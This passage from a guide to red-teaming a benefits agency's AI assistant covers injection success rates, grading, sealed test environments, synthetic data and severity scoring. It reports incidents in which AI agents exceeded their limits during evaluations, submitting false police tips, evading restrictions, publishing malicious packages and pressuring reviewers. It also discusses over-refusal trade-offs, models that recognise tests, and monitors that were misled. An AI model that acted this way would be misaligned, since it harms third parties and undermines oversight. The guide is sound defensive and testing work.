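The testers then upload the same payslip to 50 fresh claims, and the diagnosis reaches the draft in six of them. Goal 1 concerns drafts, so its attack success rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 24%. The testers find in the logs that the assistant opened the wrong file in 15 runs (30%), including those six. The agency should record this rate too, because in the other nine runs the assistant still opened a file it had no reason to read.

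An applicant who uploaded the payslip ten times would have about a 72% chance of getting the diagnosis in at least one draft. The testers don't yet know how many of these drafts a caseworker would approve, and they should state this in the finding. The urgency of the repair depends on the severity of the harm as well as the rate, because a rare leak of medical records may matter more than a common spelling mistake.

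### Reproducing and grading results

If the payslip attack succeeds 12% of the time, a single rerun will probably show nothing wrong, and ten reruns would all fail 28% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded often failed when rerun on the same model. The agency and the developer should agree on a number of reruns before arguing about whether a finding is real. At a 12% success rate, 25 reruns would produce at least one success about 96% of the time.

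Graders can also disagree about what counts as success. Suppose two people read the same 100 drafts and each flags five as leaks, with only two in common. They agree on 94 of the 100 drafts, but on only two of the eight that either of them flagged. The agency should report agreement on the flagged cases, or use a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and would be only about 0.37 here.

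When an automated judge grades the drafts, its mistakes distort the measured leak rate. The measured rate is the true rate times the share of leaks the judge catches, plus the rate of harmless drafts times the share it wrongly flags. If 1% of drafts leak and the judge catches 90% of leaks but also flags 2% of harmless drafts, the measured rate will be 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged drafts will be harmless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two systems, yet its grades produce success rates of 60% and 46% when the true rate for both is 50%. Before trusting an automated judge, the agency should have people grade a sample of its decisions, including drafts it passed.

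In the 2025 competition, AI judges made the first decision and participants could appeal to human experts. In the 2026 competition, most scenarios used a program to check whether the system had taken the harmful action and an AI judge to score how well the reply concealed it. For the payslip, a program could do most of the checking. If every invented applicant has a unique diagnosis, a simple search will show whether that diagnosis appears in someone else's letter.

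Misuse by permitted users is harder to grade, because the same request can be proper or improper depending on who asks and why. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale, a company that sells red teaming, handles a similar problem. Graders score what the user asked for before they see the model's reply, because the more dangerous the reply, the more malicious the request looks. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. They also assess the conversation as a whole, since someone can split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces. At the agency, the answers to three innocent-looking questions about a claimant's bus route, school run and doctor could together reveal where that person lives.

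In September 2026 Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as data theft, and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, for a model whose weights anyone can download. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Each prompt was a single message sent to a model rather than a deployed system, so these rates don't show what a persistent user could get by following up or how a deployed system would perform.

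### Legitimate requests that the system refuses

An assistant that refused every document would pass all the attack tests but be useless. Scale therefore also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. To test for this, it writes four versions of each topic and checks whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

Reducing one of the two kinds of error often increases the other. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's later model Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable replies to harmful single messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

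An overcautious filter at the benefits agency may do most harm to the people who most need the agency's help. A letter from a women's refuge might say "do not send anything to the family home", and the filter is meant to detect instructions like this in uploaded documents. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 documents a month, of which ten are malicious, and the filter catches nine of the ten but also blocks 2% of the legitimate documents. Staff would have to sort nine attacks from about 200 legitimate documents, each of which could be delaying someone's claim. The 300 ordinary documents in the test should therefore include letters from refuges, courts and doctors that contain such requests.

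### What a clean report can say

If the testers find no way to change the income figure, an accurate report on goal 2 might read: "We tried 60 document attacks ten times each, and spent five days attacking by hand. None changed the figure. We did not test handwritten documents or an attacker with help from staff." The report should also give the dates and the model version, and should not describe the assistant as secure.

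A reader of that report still couldn't tell whether the assistant was strong or the testers were weak. The agency could check by having an engineer outside the red team hide a few known weaknesses in the test copy beforehand. If the testers found only one of five, their clean result for goal 2 would mean little. Finding all five would make that result more credible but not conclusive, since an engineer can hide only the kinds of weakness the agency already knows about.

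## Building a test environment that matches production

The testers attack a copy of the benefits assistant, so their results apply to the live service only if the two behave alike. A mismatch can hide a weakness that affects real applicants, or produce one that the live service doesn't have. The copy also has to be isolated, because the testers will spend three weeks trying to make it leak records and send letters. Isolating it can make it less realistic, because many of the connections it needs to behave like the live service could also let records and letters out.

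### What has to match

| Part of the system | A typical difference in the copy | The false result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The copy runs the developer's newest model, while production runs last year's | Attacks fail in the copy but would work on the live service |
| Standing instructions | The copy lacks a recent paragraph telling the model to quote medical evidence | Drafts leak no diagnoses, because they never mention any |
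| Filters | Engineers switched off the upload filter to save time | Testers report attacks that the live filter would stop |
| Retrieval sources | The search covers 40 case files instead of 400,000 | A planted document turns up in almost every search, so the attack looks too reliable |
| Tools and permissions | The test account can open every file | Testers report a leak that the live permissions would prevent |
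| User roles | Everyone logs in as an administrator | Nobody learns what an ordinary caseworker could misuse |
| Monitoring | The copy has no ordinary traffic | Forty odd letters stand out at once, so detection looks too good |
| Human review | Testers check drafts one at a time | Reviewers seem to catch errors they would miss in a batch of fifty |

A test copy with stronger defenses than production is more dangerous than one with weaker defenses, because people rarely investigate a clean result. A copy with weaker defenses wastes money on unnecessary repairs, but someone will probably notice the mistake when they investigate the finding.

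Engineers can match the model version, instructions, filters and permissions cheaply, because these are mostly files and settings, but realistic case files and reviewers cost much more. Engineers should also match the setting that controls how much the model's replies vary. If it is lower in the test copy than in production, fifty runs of the same payslip may produce nearly identical drafts, and the testers could miss an attack that works 12% of the time on the live service.

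Smaller parts of the test environment can also affect the results. If the copy's document reader can't handle photographed payslips, a sentence hidden in one never reaches the model, and the testers record a failed attack. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *RedTeamCUA* when GPT-4o, an older model, often failed to find the web page that contained their attack. They point out that this doesn't show the model would have resisted the attack if it had reached the page.

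### Recording the configuration

Spring and Bawa argue that established testing methods can handle small configuration changes that completely alter an AI system's output, just as they can handle small input changes that make ordinary software behave very differently. The agency's engineers probably already have tools for tracking versions of their software, and they can use them to track the assistant's instructions, filters and permissions too.

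Each test run should have a configuration number that points to a full record. For files, the record can hold a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. The record for the payslip that leaked a diagnosis might look like this:

| Item | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Number 14, ninth day |
| Model | Exact version name, randomness setting and maximum reply length |
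| Instructions and filters | A fingerprint of each file |
| Case files | The saved set of invented applicants, and the version of the search index |
| Tools | The full list of permissions, exported from the system |
| Roles | Applicant for the upload, caseworker for the review |
| Known differences from production | Simulated mail and payments, invented applicants, little background traffic |
| Result | Wrong file opened in 15 of 50 runs, diagnosis in the draft in 6 |

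A program should write this record at the start of every run, because testers in the middle of an attack will forget to. The same program can read the live system's settings each night and list any differences from the test environment. Engineers should explain each difference in writing or remove it before testing continues.

Fingerprints can't detect changes on the developer's side, such as a new filter behind an unchanged model name. To look for these, the agency could run the same 20 ordinary documents through the copy each morning. One odd reply would mean little, but changed replies to many of the documents would be a reason to call the developer.

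Production may also change during the exercise. If engineers correct the live system's instructions partway through, the agency should probably leave the test copy unchanged until the testers finish, so that their results remain comparable. The testers can then update the copy and rerun the attacks that worked, along with a sample of those that failed.

### Sealing the copy

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on one layer of defence in its security tests, the configuration of the test environment. After models reached real systems during such tests, it set rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. A benefits office's test is less dangerous than a hacking test, but the assistant can send letters, so most of the rules are still useful. The agency could seal its copy in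 seven steps:

1. Replace the mail and payment services with simulations. The simulated mail service accepts a letter, returns a tracking number and saves the letter in a folder for the testers. The simulated payment service should also reproduce the real one's errors and delays, because the assistant may behave differently when a payment fails.
2. Create separate credentials. No password or key in the copy should open anything in production. Anthropic also wants the key to the model's programming interface kept outside the environment. A small relay can add it to each request on the way out.
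3. Block outbound connections. Anthropic's default allows a connection to the model and nothing else, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. At the agency, an engineer inside the copy could try to reach a public website, the real mail server and the live case files. Testing would start only if every attempt failed.
4. Try to break out. Anthropic asks testers to have the model examine the environment for weaknesses and then actually try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. The model has to stop and report if it succeeds.
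5. Log everything on a separate machine that the assistant cannot alter. The logs should cover documents retrieved, tools used, connections attempted and drafts approved, each with its configuration number.
6. Install a stop switch that cuts the network and cancels the copy's credentials but keeps the logs. The agency should name who may use it and practise once before the exercise.
7. Restore a saved starting state between runs, so that one attack's leftovers do not affect the next. For goal 4, which depends on a document left over from an old claim, the testers should reset only after the whole sequence.

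Anthropic also wants a program to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during each run, and to end any run that goes out of bounds. The program should not rely too heavily on the reasoning. When Anthropic later tested some new monitors on records of a serious incident, the monitors failed to detect it because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated.

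The red team's own AI tools may need closer watching than the assistant. Anthropic advises testers to confirm that every task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for other ways to finish it. The agency cannot always follow this advice, because it hopes that goal 3, sending a letter without approval, is impossible. An automated attacker that keeps failing might start probing the network instead. Limiting it to 100 attempts and ending the run automatically would reduce that risk.

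Testers should tell these tools which systems and actions are out of bounds. Anthropic recommends giving the model an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" rather than telling it that it has no access. If that claim is false, the model may conclude that the real websites it reaches are part of the test.

### Tests that reached real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It used URL shorteners, which give web addresses shorter aliases, to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages.

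*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the server belonged to a university and that one of the restricted sources was a state agency's database, which Claude queried without paying. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name most of the organisations, partly at their request.

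Claude sent an invented tip about a homicide through a Philadelphia police form. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the department about it on 7 October, two days before publishing its own account.

Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of test records that began in July 2026. It first checked security tests, which should have had no internet access, and then tests that deliberately gave Claude access so it could attempt real tasks. By October, Anthropic had found nothing as severe as the incidents it disclosed in July and September, and it described the real-world impact as minimal. As Rijo notes, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of records it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how common these actions were.

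Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably caught such behaviour. It said the tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but new cases are harder to catch than known ones, so it was sensible to wait. The suspension also prevents Anthropic from using live websites to test how Claude handles real tasks.

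Anthropic's September assessment (2026) describes four earlier and worse incidents, all in security tests where the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. The agency should therefore check that its invented employers and clinics don't share names or web addresses with real ones.

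The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on because its testers wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do and agents needed to download tools, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs overall. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

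UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring detected it, and no monitor designed for the test was running. In some runs, a badly configured prompt had also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted limits. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is building finer controls over what agents can reach. If the assistant relied on an outside service such as an address lookup, the agency could similarly allow only that connection or play back recorded replies.

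### A published environment that is both realistic and sealed

RedTeamCUA is a good model for the agency's engineers. Liao and colleagues built it to test computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a desktop and web browser much as a person would. Earlier environments tended to be either safe but crude, such as simulated tools with no screen to operate, or realistic but connected to live websites.

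The environment has two main parts, a virtual machine and a set of copied websites. An agent works in the virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps harmful actions away from the real one and can return to a saved state after each run. Liao and colleagues started with a virtual machine whose browser could visit live websites, so they added their own copies of three kinds of site: shared file storage, a discussion forum and workplace chat. The copies run on open-source software and contain data from real sources. An attacker can put text only where an ordinary user could, such as in a forum comment or a shared file. Scripts can insert that text directly into a site's database, so every run starts from the same point.

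The researchers combined 9 ordinary tasks with 24 harmful goals and 4 ways of wording them, for 864 tests. In one set of tests, they started the agent at the point where it would encounter the attack. Attacks succeeded in 7.6% of these tests for OpenAI's Operator, 42.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.2% for the most vulnerable agent. Agents attempted the harmful goal in as many as 92.5% of tests, but often lacked the skill to finish. A more capable model with the same defences might succeed, which is another reason to record attempts as well as completed attacks.

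In more realistic tests, where the agent had to find its own way from the start of the task, attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% against Opus 4.6. In the 2026 public competition, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time. The attacks and tasks were different, and Liao and colleagues had chosen cases in which the planted text matched what the user wanted to do, which favours the attacker. Even so, the gap is a reason not to apply a model's score from one environment to another.

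The agency could give the doctored payslip's text directly to the model and also send the file through the upload page. If only the direct version worked, something along the normal route must be protecting applicants, and the engineers could identify it before anyone removed it by accident.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Because of it, a model may behave differently in a sealed copy than it would with real applicants, even if every setting matches.

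By 2025 there was good evidence that AI models can recognise when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and often identified their exact purpose. Claude 3 Opus had remarked without prompting, during an information retrieval test, that it might be in a test.

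*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. At each model's best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7, which means that, given one random prompt of each kind, it would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes were far from perfect, and the result does not establish that the models acted on the distinction. But evaluation awareness appears to increase with model size, so the problem may get worse.

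Anthropic's September assessment has more direct evidence about behaviour. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, using a task that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The two newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation. Because that was true, Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

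A model that says it is in a simulation may still do harm, though. When the researchers edited the record of the original incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first accepted the model's statements about what it believed, but later said it should not have based such strong claims on them.

An artificial setting could therefore distort the agency's results in either direction. If the assistant suspects a test, it might handle a doctored payslip more carefully than usual, which would make the attack success rate too low. It might also be less careful because no real person seems to be at risk, which would make the rate too high.

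The agency can at least remove obvious clues that the environment is a copy, such as applicants called "Test User 7", case files all created on the same afternoon and a mail server with "fake" in its name. Web addresses reserved for testing are safe but just as obvious. Engineers could instead use ordinary-looking addresses that the agency owns and route them to simulated services inside the copy. After a run, testers can also ask the assistant what kind of setting it thinks it was in. Its answer is weak evidence of what it believed, but may include a clue that the engineers missed.

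Clear warnings about the limits of a test may reveal to a model that it is being tested. The agency can avoid most of this problem by giving those warnings only to the red team's tools. The assistant should keep the same instructions it has in production. The blocked network and the simulated mail service prevent harm even if those instructions don't mention them.

### Attacking the live system or a copy

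Attacking the live system, as DORA requires for selected financial firms, can reveal problems that a copy would miss. A copy contains only what its engineers knew about and remembered to include. They may have left out an old link to a payments database, or a rule at the printing contractor that puts two letters to the same address in one envelope. Staff may also respond differently to a real alert than to an exercise.

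The case for testing on a copy is stronger for AI than for most other systems, because testers have less control over what happens. A tester attacking a bank's network usually chooses each step and can stop before doing damage, but one who uploads a doctored payslip doesn't know which file the assistant will open. It might open the file of a woman hiding from a former partner, and if her new address goes out in a letter, restoring the system from a backup won't make her safe again. Applicants also haven't agreed to take part, and many cannot take their claim anywhere else.

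For the benefits assistant, harmful attacks should therefore stay in the copy. The agency can still learn a good deal from a few harmless checks in production, using an invented applicant whose address it controls:

- Upload 20 ordinary documents to both systems several times and compare the drafts. Large differences in tone, length or recommendation suggest that something doesn't match.
- Upload a payslip with a harmless hidden instruction, such as one to print the reference number twice. This checks whether the two systems are similarly vulnerable without touching anyone's records.
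- Have a caseworker approve one correct letter and let it travel through the real printing and postal services. This may reveal connections that are missing from the copy.

Suppose the harmless instruction works in 30% of runs in the copy. If production behaved the same way, ten runs would all fail only about 3% of the time, so ten failures would be good evidence of a mismatch. Ten runs are too few to detect smaller differences, because even if the rate in production were 10%, at least one run would still succeed about 65% of the time.

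For these checks, the finance team has to block payments to the invented applicant, and someone should watch each run and be able to stop it. Afterwards, staff should delete the invented case so it does not affect the agency's statistics or turn up in a later search.

The red team can also test a nearly exact match to production when a new version of the assistant is ready. Engineers can install it on the machines that will run it in production, and the red team can attack it before any real applicant has access. The agency would still need to use simulated mail and separate credentials during the attack, restore a clean state afterwards, and repeat the harmless checks once the live connections were in place.

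If production and the copy produce different results, the agency should stop relying on attacks having failed on the copy until engineers find out why. The cause may be minor, such as a different document reader, but until then the agency doesn't know which of those attacks would have worked on the real service.

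## Testing without live data

An exact copy of the benefits assistant would include the real case files of 400,000 people. The agency should leave these files out, because the red team will spend three weeks trying to make the assistant reveal them. In the payslip attack, an invented applicant's diagnosis ended up in six draft letters. If the applicant had been real, the testers would have seen their medical details, and the drafts, logs, screenshots and final report could all have held copies. That person would have given the agency those details to claim a benefit, and might never have agreed to their use in a red team exercise.

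### What the rules allow

Most of the main security standards let an organisation test with live data if someone approves it. The strictest is the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, which covers organisations that handle payment cards. The table compares it with two NIST controls, one from the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001 (2022), and one for cloud services from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Limitation of Production Data Use*. A PAN is the long number on a payment card, and "preproduction" covers development and test systems.

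| Control | Key wording | Live data in a test copy |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SA-3(2) | "Approve, document, and control the use of live data in preproduction environments" | Allowed with approval, if the copy is protected at the same level as the data |
| NIST PM-25 | "Authorize the use of personally identifiable information when such information is required" | Allowed when internal testing needs it, in limited amounts |
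| PCI DSS 6.5.5 | "Live PANs are not used in pre-production environments", with one exception | Banned, unless the copy is inside the protected card-data environment and meets every applicable requirement |
| ISO/IEC 27001, control 8.33 | "Test information shall be appropriately selected, protected and managed" | Neither banned nor expressly allowed |
| Cloud control DSP-15 | "Obtain authorization from data owners" | Allowed with authorisation, once the organisation has managed the risk |

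A federal agency could therefore load real case files into the copy and still comply with NIST's controls. NIST recommends dummy data, and placeholder data "when possible", but does not require either. The second half of SA-3(2), on equal protection, is harder to satisfy in a red team exercise because the testers are trying to defeat the protection. An approval process for ordinary software testing is designed for accidental exposure, but red teams often try to expose data on purpose, so the agency should adopt a stricter rule of its own and keep real applicants' data out of the copy altogether.

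Version 3.2.1 of PCI DSS was stricter than the current version. It barred organisations from using live card numbers for testing or development, with no exception in the wording quoted in Cloudaware's *Production data (live PANs) are not used for testing or development*. The current version also includes a warning that an expired card's number may still be live, because issuers often reuse it with a new expiry date. A benefits agency could similarly assume that closed claims are safe to use as test data, even though they still describe real people.

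Data protection law is less specific than these standards. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no rule on test environments, but it generally limits the reuse of personal data to what is necessary and to purposes compatible with the original one. Health data has extra protection. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied customers' details into a test database after a server failure and kept the database after finishing the tests and corrections. It deleted the database only after an ethical hacker gained access to it in 2019. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled in Digi's case that copying customer data to run tests and correct errors can be compatible with the original purpose, but that a company may not keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections require.

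The benefits agency could argue that testing the security of case files is closely related to paying benefits. It would be much harder to show that the test needed real names and diagnoses when invented ones would do. In the US, NIST advises organisations to ask their privacy official or lawyers whether testing is compatible with the purpose for which they collected the information.

### Masked, synthetic and marker records

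NIST suggests replacing personal data in tests with de-identified or synthetic data, in the control that myctrl.tools reproduces as *Minimize Personally Identifiable Information In Testing, Training, And Research*. Masking is a common way to de-identify records. Red teams can also use marker records, which contain invented details that exist nowhere else, so finding those details in the wrong place proves a leak.

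| Substitute | How engineers make it | What it preserves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked records | Replace names, addresses and numbers in real files | Spelling mistakes, contradictions and unusual families | The remaining details may identify someone |
| Synthetic records | Generate new people from written rules or from patterns in real files | Formats and overall proportions | Rare cases disappear, or the generator copies a real one too closely |
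| Marker records | Add unique invented details to a synthetic file | The link between a leak and the file it came from | A search misses details that the model has reworded |

Masking protects people less than it appears to. Suppose engineers remove the names from the case files of a district with 5,000 residents but leave birth dates and sex. If births were spread evenly over 80 years, there would be about 58,000 combinations of the two, and roughly 92% of residents would have a combination that no one else in the district shared. Anyone with a list of residents' birth dates could restore many of the names. Free text is riskier, because a doctor's letter may mention that the patient's brother is the town's only vet.

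NIST warns, in a control reproduced by Open Security Architecture, that some risk of re-identification always remains, and that new datasets and better analysis can increase it. A masked file that was safe enough last year may not be for this year's exercise. Masking can also distort the test. If the engineers give an applicant one false name in the case file and another on the payslip, the assistant may reject the claim because of a mismatch that the masking created.

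Synthetic records avoid most of the privacy problem if engineers write them from rules, such as "one applicant in six rents from a relative". Engineers can also easily generate enough of them to fill a search index with 400,000 files. But if one real applicant in 5,000 has an address that a court has ordered the agency to keep secret, the live service would hold about 80 such files. A sample of 2,000 synthetic applicants would have a 67% chance of containing none, even if the generator got every proportion right. In that case, the testers would never try the attack that could do the most harm.

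A generator that learns from real files may reproduce a rare case almost unchanged if it has only a few examples to learn from. The most unusual applicants are therefore the hardest to represent both realistically and safely. A former caseworker should probably write these applicants' files by hand, combining features from many cases and inventing the details.

Marker records give testers clear evidence, but only of leaks they can recognise. If an invented applicant earns 1,317.42 a month and the assistant puts their yearly income of 15,809.04 into a stranger's letter, a search for the monthly figure will miss it. Each file should therefore contain several kinds of marker, such as an unusual surname, an odd amount and a rare diagnosis. A person should also read some of the drafts in which the search found nothing. The markers have to look ordinary so that they don't reveal the test.

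PCI DSS requires organisations to remove test data and test accounts before a system goes into production. If the benefits agency left an invented applicant with a convincing payslip in its system, it might start paying out real money on that claim.

### Real data inside the model and the index

A copied AI system can still contain live data after its case files are replaced, because a language model can memorise passages of its training text and repeat them. OMB tells federal agencies to assess the risk that models will reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop them. It adds that this risk varies between models, and that agencies should not assume a model poses the same privacy risks as the data itself.

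For the benefits agency, it matters most whether anyone trained the model on the agency's records. A model that the agency rents unchanged may have memorised personal details from public web pages, but it cannot have memorised case files that its developer never received. If the agency or the developer fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 50,000 old decision letters, the test copy may contain traces of real applicants, whatever records the engineers load with it.

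The agency then has three options. It could test the original model without the extra training, but the results might not apply to the live service. It could fine-tune a second model on invented letters, which costs more and may still behave differently. Or it could copy the production model and protect the copy as live data, since it may contain some. For most agencies, copying the production model is probably best for this year's exercise, as long as they train the next version on invented or carefully masked letters.

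An agency that plans to fine-tune a model can measure memorisation by using invented letters as markers. Before training starts, engineers add a few dozen of these letters to the training set, some once and others ten times, because models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in the training set. Testers later try to make the model reproduce them. If it reproduces letters that appeared only once, it can probably reproduce real letters too.

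The search index is easier to overlook. To make documents searchable, a system usually cuts them into passages and stores the text alongside lists of numbers that represent its meaning. An engineer who empties the case-file database but copies the index therefore still copies text from the real documents. Real text may also remain in sample letters within the standing instructions, in saved conversations, and in the filter's store of blocked uploads. The engineers should rebuild the index from invented documents and replace or remove the rest of the real text.

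To check for live card numbers in test data, PCI DSS assessors review policies, watch the testing process, interview staff and examine the data itself. Before the testers arrive, the agency could have an employee who already has access to the live records search the whole test copy for real claim numbers and bank account numbers. These are better search terms than names, which will sometimes match by coincidence.

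If a person the testers don't recognise still appears in a draft, they should stop, as the rules of engagement require, and find out where the details came from. They can check the logs to see whether the assistant retrieved the details from a document. If it didn't, the model either memorised them or made them up, and testers cannot tell which by reading the draft. A privacy officer outside the red team should check the live records, so that the testers don't see any more of those records.

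### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has tried a middle course, testing with real conversations after removing identifying details. Its researchers described an early version in 2025, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reported a larger study. The researchers cut off each ChatGPT conversation after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the bad replies, and the researchers compared the rates with those observed once the newer model was in use.

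The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI says it used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve models, removed identifiers automatically, and published only aggregate findings. The study also excluded temporary chats, business customers' conversations and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files.

Using real conversations made the tests much more lifelike. A model asked to tell tests from real use labelled about 5% of both the real and the simulated conversations as tests, but at least 98.9% of the runs from conventional evaluations. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

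It predicted exact rates less well. For one fault, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. Realistic records would therefore not make up for a test copy of the benefits assistant that poorly matches the live system.

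In the same study, Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to their release. The predictions were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Avoiding private data therefore seems to reduce accuracy only modestly, and part of the loss is due to WildChat's age. The comparison does not measure how much safer people would be if evaluators did not use their private conversations.

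Testing without live data loses more accuracy for systems that use tools. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with tool use. This result is more relevant to the benefits assistant because it searches files and sends letters.

Williams and colleagues made simulated tools realistic mainly by supplying real data. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a second model imitated the tools' replies. At first, a judge mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the second model had the original session, the code files, past tool replies and read-only access to live services. At the benefits agency, the equivalent material would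 be applicants' case files. Read-only access would stop the assistant from changing those files, but not from leaking them.

The agency has other reasons to be cautious about copying this method. Most of the agency's input arrives as attachments, which OpenAI excluded. Applicants who need money for rent may not feel free to refuse when the agency asks to use their documents. Past documents mostly show how honest people use the service, so they would help much more with the blurred scans in goal 5 than with hidden instructions. Even a large sample can miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

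A safer version would keep the documents where they are. Caseworkers who already have access could review a few hundred past uploads and record only the patterns, such as how many photographs are tilted or which page people forget. The red team would then create new documents with the same faults. The caseworkers could start with complaints when choosing which uploads to review. OpenAI similarly uses automated judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour.

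### Storing and deleting test logs

The logs contain attacks that may still work on the live service, even if every applicant is invented. Only the testers and the engineers making repairs should be able to open them, and the agency should record who does. Managers can make most decisions from a report that describes each attack's effect without its exact text.

ISO/IEC requires organisations to protect their logs and to delete information they no longer need, but leaves the period to them. The agency could divide its records into three groups:

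- **Attack inputs, configuration records and results**, which contain only invented people, can stay in an encrypted store until the following year's exercise, so that testers can compare the two.
- **Full recordings of screens and network traffic** take up more space and are more likely to contain something unexpected. The agency can delete them once the testers have confirmed the repairs.
- **Anything about a real person** should go straight to the privacy officer, who decides whether the agency must notify that person or a regulator. The testers delete their own copies and keep a description of the failure with the personal details removed.

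The developer may also hold a set of attack records, because every attack on a rented model passes through its service. OMB recommends contract terms that protect government data from unauthorised disclosure and stop vendors from training their commercial products on it without the agency's express permission. It also wants agencies to ensure that vendors don't train directly on test data, since a model can learn to pass a known test without improving elsewhere. The agency should therefore agree a deletion date with the developer too, and share only the attack records it needs for repairs.

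After each deletion date, someone should search the agency's mailboxes, shared folders and backups for the marker surnames. Since these names exist nowhere else, any match outside the encrypted store is a copy that somebody forgot to delete.

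## How severity sets the deadline for a fix

The benefits agency has to decide how serious the payslip weakness is before it can set a deadline for fixing it. The attack put another applicant's diagnosis into six of 50 draft letters. The agency would have between three and 90 days, depending on which published scheme it follows and how it interprets that scheme. The main schemes suit ordinary software better than AI.

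### What CVSS measures

Security teams rate most software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an association of such teams. The scorer records whether someone can attack over the internet, how hard the attack is, whether it requires an account, and whether a victim has to do anything. The scorer then rates the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 rates damage to connected systems separately, which OWASP considers particularly important for AI agents because a compromised agent can affect everything it can reach. Scores below 4.0 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 9.0 or above are Critical.

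The payslip attack works over the internet, is simple, needs only an ordinary applicant's account, and reaches a draft without anyone's help. Its CVSS score is 5.3 (Medium) if the scorer treats the disclosure of one stranger's diagnosis as a low loss of confidentiality, or 7.1 (High) if the scorer treats it as a high loss. Both scores are defensible, because CVSS allows the higher rating when a small amount of information can do direct, serious harm.

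Neither score reflects the 12% success rate, because CVSS has no field for how often an attack works. A payslip attack that worked every time could get the same score.

The base score also measures damage to systems and data rather than to people. Version 4.0 has an optional safety rating, but it covers physical injury and doesn't change the base score. If an honest applicant's blurred scan led the assistant to recommend stopping a payment, the applicant might miss the rent, but CVSS would have nothing to score because there would be no attacker and no breach.

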